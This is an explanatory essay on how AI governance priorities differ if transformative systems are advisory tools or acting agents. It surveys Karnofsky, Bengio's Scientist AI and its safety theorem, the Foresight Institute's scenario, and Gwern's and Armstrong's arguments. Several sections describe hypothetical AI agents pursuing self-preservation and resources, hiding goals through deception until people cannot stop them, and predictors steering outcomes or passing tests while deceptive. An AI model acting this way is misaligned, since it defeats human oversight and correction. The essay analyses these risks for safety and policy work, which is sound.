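# How AI governance priorities change if the first transformative systems are tools rather than agents

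## What separates a tool from an agent, and why policy might depend on it

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, company rules and international agreements that people use to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Most proposals assume something about what an AI system does. Writers on AI usually call a system a tool if it gives advice that a person reads before deciding and acting, and an agent if it carries out the work itself, such as booking a flight for someone who asks for one. They disagree about which kind the most powerful systems will be, or ought to be.

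The answer matters to anyone who has to rank policies. A legislature can pass only a few AI bills in a session and a regulator can staff only a few inspection teams, but there are many policies to choose from, including human approval of AI decisions, liability for damage, limits on computing power, and barriers against misuse. A ministry that expects agents may spend its budget on ways to stop a runaway system. If the systems that arrive only give advice, much of that spending will have achieved little, and people who use the advice to do harm will have faced few barriers.

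The tool case still deserves attention even though agents are already in wide use. Governments could decide to keep the most powerful systems advisory, and some organisations already let AI advise but not act. The tool case is also an easy way to test whether a policy rests on an assumption about autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person approving or directing each step. The test is to ask what the policy would be worth if the system could only give advice.

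### Karnofsky's distinction

The best-known version of the distinction comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. Among other complaints, he objected that the institute assumed such an AI would pursue a goal in the world, when he saw no reason why it had to.

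Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. In the first step, both calculate which action, A, would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. In the second, the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions also score well on P, while the agent executes A.

All the difficult thinking happens in step one, so a tool in this sense can be as intelligent as an agent. In an earlier email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute, Karnofsky wrote out his imagined system as a few lines of code (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes against what the user asked for, and selects the action with the best score. Its last line reports that action to the user. Replacing that line with an instruction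 to carry out the action would make the program an agent.

Karnofsky's everyday example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that nothing would lead Google Maps to deceive users, because it isn't driven by a single quantity that deception would increase. He also told Tallinn that it doesn't drive your car unless you manage to connect the car to it. He thought nearly all software could run this way, including Watson, the quiz program that spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!* but could just as well have listed its top candidates with a score for each. So by default he pictured a machine with general, human-level intelligence as a tool.

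A tool's summary of its plan is the weak point in human review. Stuart Armstrong's reply, *Tools versus agents*, pointed out that the best plan for an ambitious goal such as curing all diseases will be a long series of specific actions, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician. A person can judge such a plan only through the system's own account of where it leads. If the designers chose a poor standard for a good summary, the person may misunderstand what they are approving. Armstrong assumed a superintelligent system, and a commenter objected that Karnofsky had in mind something more transparent and less powerful. Both seem right about their own case. Anyone can check a route against a map, but the problem gets worse as plans become harder to check.

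### Three things people mean by "tool"

Google Maps is an easy example of a tool partly because it cannot act on the road, has no goals of its own (at least on Karnofsky's account), and deals only with routes. People use "tool" to mean any of these three properties, often without noticing the difference, but a system can have any one of them without the other two.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) distinguishes tools from agents by three properties, all of them matters of degree. The first is affordances, the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, however brilliant, has none. The second is goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained to sort items into classes only by matching the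 data is not goal-directed, but it gains a preference if its developers give one class double weight. The third is intelligence, which a developer can confine to a narrow field, such as one medical task.

A chatbot that can only print text has no power to act, but it can discuss almost any subject. Its developers have also usually trained it on human ratings, which Bengio and colleagues count as a source of goal-directedness. The task scheduler on an office computer can act, but it has no preference about the results. It runs whatever job someone has entered, such as a backup or a batch of invoices. A self-driving car works in a narrow field, but it both acts and has a goal, which is to reach its destination.

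| System | Can it act? | Is it goal-directed? | Is its field narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot that only prints text | No | To some degree | No |
| Task scheduler | Yes | No | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scheduler is admittedly a simple system. An intelligent system that acts without goals is harder to find, because whoever sets up a language model to act in the world usually writes a goal into its instructions.

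Some systems are borderline. A video feed only suggests videos and the viewer chooses what to click, but its operator may have tuned it to maximise viewing. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) would count some recommendation systems as agents if they keep a lasting record of the user, optimise towards a goal and have a real effect, but would exclude many others.

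The word "agent" is no better defined. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) found that people apply it to systems ranging from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, reported no widely accepted definition and instead used a loose set of properties that lists direct effect on the world and goal-directedness separately. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that ordinary software has long had such properties one at a time: background programs act unprompted, and planning programs pursue objectives. General-purpose systems that combine these properties are new.

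The power to act is the most practical dividing line for policy. An inspector can list what a system is permitted to do, but finding out what goals it has, if any, requires understanding the inside of a model, which nobody yet does well. So "tool" here means an AI system that gives information or recommendations and leaves every action in the world to a person, and "agent" means one that takes actions itself, over several steps, to complete a task. A tool can be very general under these definitions. It can also be goal-directed, which is why Armstrong's worry about summaries remains relevant.

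### How a model gets the power to act

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It can act when ordinary software around it, called a scaffold, feeds it observations and carries out what it proposes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the scaffold's main jobs. The scaffold combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any results so far into one input, converts the model's output into a form other programs accept, and may check that an outside program is safe to use.

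Suppose someone asks an assistant to move a dentist's appointment. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of functions it can call. The model produces a line in an agreed format that means "read Thursday's calendar". The scaffold recognises the format, fetches the entries and adds them to the model's next input. The model then produces a line with a new slot, and the scaffold updates the calendar. Throughout, the model produces only text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises this cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, and treats it as the distinguishing feature of an agent.

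Small changes to the scaffold can turn the assistant from a tool into an agent. If the software only displays the new slot and the user types it in, the assistant is a tool. If the software enters the slot itself but waits for a click first, the assistant is an agent with little autonomy. The model is the same in every version. Companies routinely make changes of this kind. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) records that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their chatbots a ready-made Google Calendar connection in April and August 2025, respectively.

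In 2011, Tallinn warned Karnofsky that a trivial "master" program would turn a question-answering system into a powerful optimiser by repeatedly asking it for the best next step and then taking that step. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably easy to do, but doubted that sensible people would want to do it.

### What "transformative" means

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version, under which any one of three things would be enough:

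- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that itself drives such a transition;
- AI that could perform, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages as of 2016;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

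Others use the phrase more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky wrote his definition, later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change.

The definition concerns effects, so it doesn't require human-like breadth or, strictly speaking, autonomy. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. People could run all of those experiments themselves. However, a system that met the definition by replacing most paid work would almost have to be an agent, since so much of that work consists of doing things.

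### Four routes to harm

Whether a policy is still useful if AI systems are tools rather than agents depends mostly on which harm it addresses. The relevant harms are accidents, misuse by outsiders, misuse by the people in charge of the system, and loss of control.

Both tools and agents can cause accidents. If a tool makes up a figure for a safe drug dose and a doctor trusts it, the error can harm the patient. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. They add that agents increase the risk because people have less chance to step in before the damage occurs.

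Outsiders who misuse AI, such as fraudsters, hackers or terrorists, often need only advice from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that general-purpose systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could ask Scientist AI, their design for a system without goals, for help with a bioweapon or election propaganda.

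Misuse by those in charge means the government, company or army running the system turns it against other people. Karnofsky acknowledged this danger from the start. He told Tallinn that a superhuman predictor that only printed its answers would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the machine getting loose. In his view, safety depended on users with good intentions who would accept checks and balances. Institutions would have to ensure this, because the software's design does not.

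A system's power to act matters most for the risk of loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) adds the condition that regaining control must be very difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system poses this danger only if it has affordances (the power to act), goals and intelligence, and that removing any one of the three would prevent most forms of loss of control.

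Some risks of losing control remain even if AI systems cannot act by themselves. A goal-directed tool might still achieve its goals through the people who follow its advice, and Bengio and colleagues accept that even a system sealed off from the internet can affect the world through its operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes passive loss of control, in which a society relies on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes. Cutting a system's connections to the outside world would not protect a ministry that approves whatever the system recommends.

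### Robust and reversing policies

A robust policy is worth adopting whether the systems are tools or agents. Hardening hospital networks against intrusion is an example, since it helps the hospital whether an attacker took advice from an AI system or sent an agent to break in. A reversing policy helps in one case and is useless or harmful in the other. For example, a rule that operators must be able to halt a running system within seconds could let them stop an agent halfway through a task, but halting a tool doesn't take back dangerous advice it has already given.

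Reversing policies are especially hazardous when governments have to legislate early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too soon can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for one way that early laws go wrong. Lawmakers choose a technical term to stand in for what they care about, but the term never matches it or stops matching it, and the law becomes ineffective or even counterproductive.

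In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed. Officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade as chips improved, and the controls became less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries and may have hurt American industry. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit. A statute that applied only to "autonomous" AI would invite similar evasion, since a company could pay an employee to approve whatever the system proposed and register the product as a tool.

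## The view that the first powerful systems should be tools

Some researchers think people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from systems that only answer questions. In 2012 this view looked like a forecast of where software was heading. Agents have since spread widely, so defenders of the view now present it as a recommendation about what developers should build. Much of their work aims to show that a very capable tool would still give honest answers.

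### Tools as the default picture

Karnofsky assumed by default that powerful systems would be tools, partly because software kept overtaking people in new fields without becoming any more like an agent. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any of them out. If so, programmers could always leave out the last step.

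Karnofsky thought that building an agent first would be extremely dangerous. The Singularity Institute hoped to design one whose goals matched human values closely enough that people could safely let it reshape the world. Even if the institute built such an agent and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. A tool would allow such testing, and it might even help researchers work out what goals a safe agent should have.

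Critics told Karnofsky that a powerful AI would have to rewrite its own code, and that this would turn it into an agent. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce another tool. Others worried that a tool would have to go out and collect data. Karnofsky thought it could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect, and that people could drop their reviews of these recommendations one at a time as the process proved reliable. He had less to say against the prediction that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power quickly. He argued that anyone that reckless wouldn't wait for a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents.

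Modern systems only partly match the tool Karnofsky described. A developer can still leave out the scaffold, but Karnofsky had in mind a scoring calculation that a programmer had written and a user could inspect. A language model's judgement comes from training, which may also have given it goals, and leaving out the scaffold wouldn't remove them.

### Why Bengio fears capable agents

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the research organisation LawZero, addressed this problem with twelve co-authors in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). The paper traces unwanted goals to two standard training methods. The first is training a model to imitate human writing. People want to survive and sometimes deceive each other, and the model can pick up both tendencies from what they write. The second is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for getting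 results. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent is likely to pursue both even if nobody asked it to.

A weak agent with such goals can do only limited damage, because people can switch it off or bargain with it, and a knowledgeable system without goals has no reason to resist them. Bengio and his co-authors fear an agent that has both such goals and enough skill at persuasion, programming and deception to hide them until people can no longer stop it. They don't expect bargaining to help much by then, since deals tend to hold only while neither side is sure of winning. The agent could harm people without hating them, much as humans have driven many species to extinction without intending to.

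The co-authors don't claim to know how likely this is. They cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers gave superintelligence more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and they appeal to the precautionary principle, which has guided decisions about geoengineering and about experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. Precaution by itself is mostly a reason to wait. To offer something besides delay, they proposed Scientist AI, a system with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They foresee three main uses:

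- Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments, which would speed up research in fields such as healthcare.
- Developers could use it as a guardrail, a check that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.
- AI researchers could use it to find safer ways of building superintelligent systems.

The guardrail is valuable because people build agents. A government that funded Scientist AI in the hope that AI would take the form of tools would therefore get some benefit even if agents became dominant.

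### How to train a predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026, revised July 2026) turns the proposal into a mathematical argument about one component, a predictor that receives a question and some context and returns a probability. The paper is theoretical. It sets out requirements that a training process should meet and argues that a predictor trained this way would very probably be safe.

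An ordinary language model learns to continue what people have written, including their threats and flattery. In this approach, software first marks each record in the text as a fact or a claim. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. The software records everything else as a claim, along with who made it, where and when. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor can learn from that record without treating the claim as true or learning to talk like its author.

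This marking would achieve little if the predictor learned only what people tend to say. So whenever a record shows an author making a claim, training must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations, and the predictor must give it a probability. If many doctors praise a drug, the drug may work, or its maker may have paid them. If the drug works, that also explains the trial results and the recoveries of patients who never read the praise. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour facts because a single fact can explain many scattered records. They offer this as an assumption for others to test, and they haven't yet written the software that would do the marking.

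Training aims to make the predictor's answers match a Bayesian posterior. A prior assigns a plausibility to each possible account of the world before anyone looks at the evidence, and the prior used here favours accounts with short descriptions. The evidence then adds weight to the accounts that explain it well, and the result is the posterior. The training error reaches zero only when the predictor's answers match the posterior exactly. No computer could work out the whole posterior, so a neural network approximates it, and more computing power should bring the network closer.

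In this scheme, "honest" means only that the predictor gives the probability its prior and data support, whatever effect the answer may have. The predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages over several sets of statements. A user can read these statements, which partly answers Armstrong's worry about relying on a system's own summary. However, they would not reveal beliefs that the network cannot put into words, and Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem.

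The most important rule for keeping goals out of the predictor is that training must never reward it for the consequences of its answers. Suppose a company releases several election forecasters and keeps whichever proves most accurate. A forecaster that swayed voters towards its own predictions would have an advantage, and after enough rounds the company might end up with a very persuasive one. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about, or to choose between saved versions by checking errors made after release. Developers can still add later events to a new dataset, as ordinary evidence for another round of training.

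The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers. A participant in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 online discussion, noticed that this would be difficult for a tool, because it is unclear whether it should predict what happens if people take the recommended action or what happens if the program recommends it. The 2026 design treats releasing an answer as an intervention in the world, which can change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

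Some forecasts come true because somebody publishes them. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but a forecast that the bank will survive might also prove correct. Ordinary code outside the predictor then selects which forecast to release, using written criteria that an auditor can check, such as a preference for the less harmful outcome. People therefore sometimes have to decide which outcome they prefer, even when the system only answers questions.

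There is also a formal test of whether training is neutral about outcomes. The test swaps futures that the prior rates as equally likely, and a neutral training process treats a predictor and its swapped version alike. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a point that moves left or right at each step, partly in response to the published forecast. Neutrality rules out a predictor that steers the point from either side towards a spot on the right, but it would allow one that steers the point towards the exact centre. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world contains, which they do not analyse.

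The last safeguard is a guardrail around the predictor. Suppose someone asks whether a software flaw would expose a hospital's records, and the designers have listed mass theft of medical data as a harm to prevent. Before releasing the answer, the software uses the predictor to estimate how likely the theft is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If the difference reaches a set threshold, the user gets no prediction. The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts about as much as a rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100.

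This rule assumes that not answering is the cautious choice. That is reasonable for most questions about hospital software, but a doctor with a patient in danger may be worse off without an answer. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### What the safety bound proves

The same predictor supplies both the answer and the estimate of its harm, so a predictor with a hidden aim could get dangerous answers past the guardrail by underestimating their harm. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Designers choose a harm and decide how much added risk of it they will accept. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, it would raise that risk by more than this amount compared with a system that never answers.

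The theorem states that at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most *R* × *C*. Both factors are defined using groups of predictors with roughly equal error. *R* is the largest fraction of any group that is dangerous before training, when the predictors' settings are still random. *C* is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, this probability would be at most one in a million.

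The proof is short, and Bengio and colleagues call it algebraic once one grants that *C* has a limit. The theorem is reassuring only if both *R* and *C* are small. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. For a mental-health chatbot to gradually damage 100 healthy users, for example, its guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. *C* should be small too, because training never rewards consequences and so does not select for the rare dangerous predictors.

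The 10,000 errors might not be independent, though. A neural network that has learned the wrong idea of what manipulation looks like will probably apply it in every conversation, so a single mistake produces all the wrong approvals. Bengio and colleagues say their number is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other things the predictor has learned. That seems plausible for crude mistakes but less so for subtle ones. Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly for a real system. Finding many dangerous predictors in testing would show that *R* is large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

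Readers who doubt the argument about *C* can rely on a weaker result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as an ideal guardrail, one that uses the posterior itself. The result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough. It also requires that the ideal guardrail be adequate. Someone has to check this for each use, because the guardrail examines one answer at a time and many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk.

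Bengio and colleagues exclude a great deal from the guarantee:

- people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm;
- honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power;
- dangers that the data don't reveal, or data that somebody has selected in order to steer the result;
- hostile queries written to trick the system;
- several predictors that interact with one another;
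- agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

The theorem therefore covers only loss of control through aims that arise inside the predictor, which is part of one of the four routes to harm. A patient could still get a wrong dose because the trials were too small, and a government could still use an honest predictor against its opponents. Bengio now thinks that human abuse of power is probably the more likely catastrophe. A regulator who accepted the whole proof would still need policies for accidents and misuse.

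### Turning a predictor into an agent

Tallinn's warning about a trivial "master" program applies to Scientist AI as much as to the tool Karnofsky imagined. One commenter in the *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* discussion argued that anyone who could build a general-purpose tool could also build an agent, and that people would want agents no less than they already did. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it questions and feeding back the results.

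Suppose a company wants to win a contract. Its software drafts 1,000 possible emails to the client and uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to lead to a signature. It sends the email with the highest estimate, adds the client's reply to the context and repeats the process. Together, the software and the predictor form an agent that pursues the contract, even though the predictor itself doesn't have that goal and gives honest estimates.

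Bengio and colleagues don't dispute any of this. In their 2026 design, developers put the agency into ordinary code around the predictor, where an auditor can read the system's goal and the harms it must avoid. That is an improvement on goals buried in a neural network. However, choosing the best of 1,000 emails favours any email whose chances the predictor has overestimated or whose harm it has missed. The more options the software searches, the more likely it is to find such a mistake. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm able to withstand this kind of search would arguably solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend. They can manage with an imperfect definition because they use it only to screen answers, whereas an agent that searches for actions would be much more likely to find its flaws.

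Their guarantee also limits how an agent can learn. The predictor may consult databases or run simulations, as long as developers judge those steps by whether they improve its answers. The proof would no longer apply if the predictor were trained on feedback from its own actions in the world, which is how reinforcement learning on real tasks works.

Bengio replied to the objection in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview with Wiblin (2026) recorded on 16 April. He said he should have explained the idea better, because he had concentrated on predictors without goals while the world was demanding agents. He now plans to begin with the guardrail and then build an agent from the predictor. The agent would choose actions based on how likely they are to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio said much the same mathematics would give the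 agent the same kind of guarantee.

He may be right, but the safety proof for the agent has not yet appeared. The paper that followed in June does not cover agents and lists the case for their safety as future work. A reader commenting on Wiblin's summary also couldn't see how an agent built from predictions alone would match one that learns directly from acting.

The reply changes the tool view's recommendation. Karnofsky offered tools as an alternative to agents, but if Bengio's plan works, an honest predictor is a safer part from which to build agents, and developers have less reason to stop at tools. If the plan fails, the predictor may still be safe by itself, but anyone who has it can add a loop and create an agent without the guarantee. In both cases, the remaining recommendation is that developers build the honest predictor before the most capable agents. For a regulator, the training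 method then matters at least as much as whether the finished product can act.

### The Foresight Institute's picture of 2035

Society could also choose tools without waiting for a new way of training them. In *AI Pathways*, published by the Foresight Institute in August 2025, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers describe a world that scales up tools instead of agents. The institute presents their scenario, which looks ahead to 2035, as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction. In it, advanced systems, often specialised in one field, speed up progress while people keep making the judgements. These systems provide many of the benefits that others expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost everything.

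In the scenario, national and regional funds own shares in computing infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories and pay dividends to citizens, but poverty remains a problem.

Petrini and Erkers define Tool AI as having limited agency and limited generality, so it can include a narrow machine that does one job by itself, such as a warehouse robot. A government that wanted the future they describe would have to restrict systems that are both general and autonomous, but it could allow warehouse robots. If it took "tool" to mean a system that never acts in the world, it would have to ban the robots too.

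Nearly every expert interviewed for the report preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The Foresight Institute lists 13 contributors to the scenario, including the economist Anton Korinek and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and adds that they don't necessarily endorse it. People who agree to help with a project about tools may well be more sympathetic to tools than their colleagues. A commenter on the launch post had found little support for banning agents in his own surveys, including one on the Effective Altruism Forum in which only one of 39 votes favored a ban.

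The two results may be compatible. The surveys implied a permanent ban, and a member of the project team replied that the interviewees mostly saw tools as a good interim solution and might have answered differently if asked about a permanent choice. On this account, tools appeal mainly because they preserve options. A society that begins with tools can still build AGI later, once it has got used to them and set up institutions to handle it. If it begins with AGI and regrets it, going back could be much harder.

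The option may stay open for less time than expected, because tools that accelerate every other science would presumably accelerate AI research too, including research on agents. The interval would then be useful only if governments used it to prepare, or limited that research while they prepared.

### What this view asks of governments

Supporters of tool AI mostly want governments to treat the direction of AI as something people can choose. An essay in Prospect complains that almost everyone in the industry regards AGI as inevitable, and says society must first choose between AGI and AI designed as a tool for humans. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* makes the most sweeping demand, which is to stop the development of uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while continuing to build many other kinds of AI, along with institutions to manage them. Such a ban would achieve little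 without a way to tell which systems it covers, and Foresight's robots show that the ability to act is too broad a test.

Other requests are for money. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the spring of 2026. It plans to train small predictors from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to retrain existing models with the new method, which is quicker but gives up the mathematical guarantees. Bengio told Wiblin that he hoped to raise hundreds of millions of dollars with help from governments, but a full-scale system would cost billions. If the predictor worked, the money would be well spent whether the first transformative systems were tools or agents, since people could use the predictor as an adviser or as a check on agents.

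Bengio's most urgent request is that AI companies stop designing the next generation of AI with systems they can't trust, because a deceptive system could pass its tests and then shape its successors. This applies to tools as well as agents, because an engineer who implements a system's recommended design gives it nearly as much influence over the next model as if it had written the code itself.

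He also wants an international agreement, starting with a group of democracies, under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate one another. Rivals such as the United States and China would need ways to verify each other's compliance, so he asks governments to fund research on verification methods now. Michael Dickens, who commented on the interview, thought Scientist AI would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligence. Without a ban, he expected a few careful people to ask Scientist AI whether their plans were safe, and many others to ask it how to build a superintelligence.

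## The view that tools will be turned into agents

Karnofsky doubted that sensible people would turn a powerful tool into an agent. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, expected most users to want an agent. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes two arguments. The economic argument is that an agent gets more done because it doesn't wait for a person to approve each step. The learning argument is that a system able to act can choose what to study, and so becomes more intelligent than one that only answers questions. A government that accepts only the economic argument can respond by making agents more expensive to use. If Gwern is also right about learning, a country that restricts its AI systems to giving advice will get worse advice than it would from agents.

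### The reviewer becomes the slowest step

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. Let *h* be the share of the original time that people spend reviewing and deciding, and let *k* be the number of times faster AI does everything else. The whole job then runs *S* times faster:

*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

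Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a person spends 10 of them checking and approving the work, so *h* is 0.1. If AI does the rest 100 times faster, the other 90 hours shrink to 54 minutes. The job then takes 10.9 hours, a speedup of about 9.2 times. Making the AI ten times faster again raises the speedup only to 9.9, and no improvement in the AI can raise it past 10, because the reviewer still needs 10 hours.

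Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the speed, a limit that a competitor without an overseer doesn't face.

The formula also shows why the temptation to drop the reviewer grows as AI improves. When AI doubles the speed of the other work, dropping the reviewer cuts the job from 55 hours to 45. When AI makes that work 100 times faster, dropping the reviewer cuts the job from 10.9 hours to 54 minutes. A manager might well keep the reviewer in the first case and not in the second.

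Sometimes the human reviewer stops being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. Gwern reports that by around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding the games.

However, Amdahl's law describes a single job in which each step waits for the one before. A hospital with 10,000 letters to check can hire more reviewers to work at the same time, which costs money but needn't cause much delay. Hiring more people doesn't help a trading firm that has to make each decision in microseconds. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest where each decision depends on the last and competitors win by being faster. Gwern also expected regulation, the fear of rare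 disasters and the risk of many systems failing together to slow adoption, or even stop it in places.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

The learning argument starts from the fact that a system learns much more from some data than from other data. A program trained to recognize pets on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat may label every pet a dog. It would be more accurate if it could select more cat photos to learn from.

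The advantage can be large. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a machine part fails, to within 1% of the possible range. If it sees results from randomly chosen temperatures, it will need something like 100 tests. If it can choose each temperature, it needs only seven, because it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with every test.

Gwern's best-known example is the Go program AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in those records.

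Gwern finds similar choices almost everywhere in machine learning, including which parts of an input a network gives the most weight to and how long it computes. This idea of action covers much more than acts like booking a flight. A chatbot that gives more weight to the important words in a question is still a tool if it only prints an answer. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and the finished program could have been used only to suggest moves to human players.

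The learning argument therefore applies mostly to training. A developer could train a system by letting it act in simulations and then sell it only as an adviser. The adviser would keep most of what it had learned, along with any goals it had picked up. Bengio wants to prevent a predictor from picking up such goals by never rewarding it for results. Subjects that nobody can simulate well are an exception. A system that runs real chemistry experiments and chooses each one based on the last result can learn faster than an adviser that waits for people to carry out its suggestions.

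### An agent that declines to act

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so it does as well as the tool when acting is useless and better when acting helps. He adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by trying things out.

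Both conditions are hard to meet where mistakes cause serious harm. For example, an agent that manages a power grid can't learn when not to intervene by trial and error, because it would cause hundreds of blackouts in the process.

Even if an agent meets these conditions, Gwern's proof covers only how well it does the task, and a company also has to pay for failures. Suppose automatic payment saves $5 of staff time per invoice, but once in 10,000 invoices the agent makes a $100,000 mistake that a reviewer would have caught. The expected loss is $10 per invoice, so the company should keep the reviewer. It may also face lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and it has to protect the agent's passwords from hackers. Some of these costs arise as soon as the agent has access to the bank account, even if the agent never uses it. Gwern mentions legal regulation and rare disasters in his general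 remarks on adoption, but leaves them out of his proof.

The company's calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If customers bear most of the $100,000 and can't make the company compensate them, the company still removes the reviewer to save the $5.

### When the best plan is to use an agent

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might even recommend its own conversion into an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, a good plan will use the most effective resources, and one of those is the AI itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to run the AI as an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better this plan is. The plan might do this less openly, by copying the AI's software into another program or by leading people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

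Commenters replied that compilers, digital watches and many other tools have never become agents. One of them argued that a tool instructed to do a limited task and stop would simply stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not the plan, so the tool can recommend that somebody build an agent and then stop as instructed.

It seems that a tool could recommend using an AI agent, but only if its own use is among the options it can evaluate. Google Maps can't evaluate that option because it searches only for routes. A language model can discuss AI products as easily as anything else. An office manager who asks one how to clear a backlog of 10,000 invoices may well be told that an AI agent could do it. The model needs no hidden motive to give this answer, which may be good advice.

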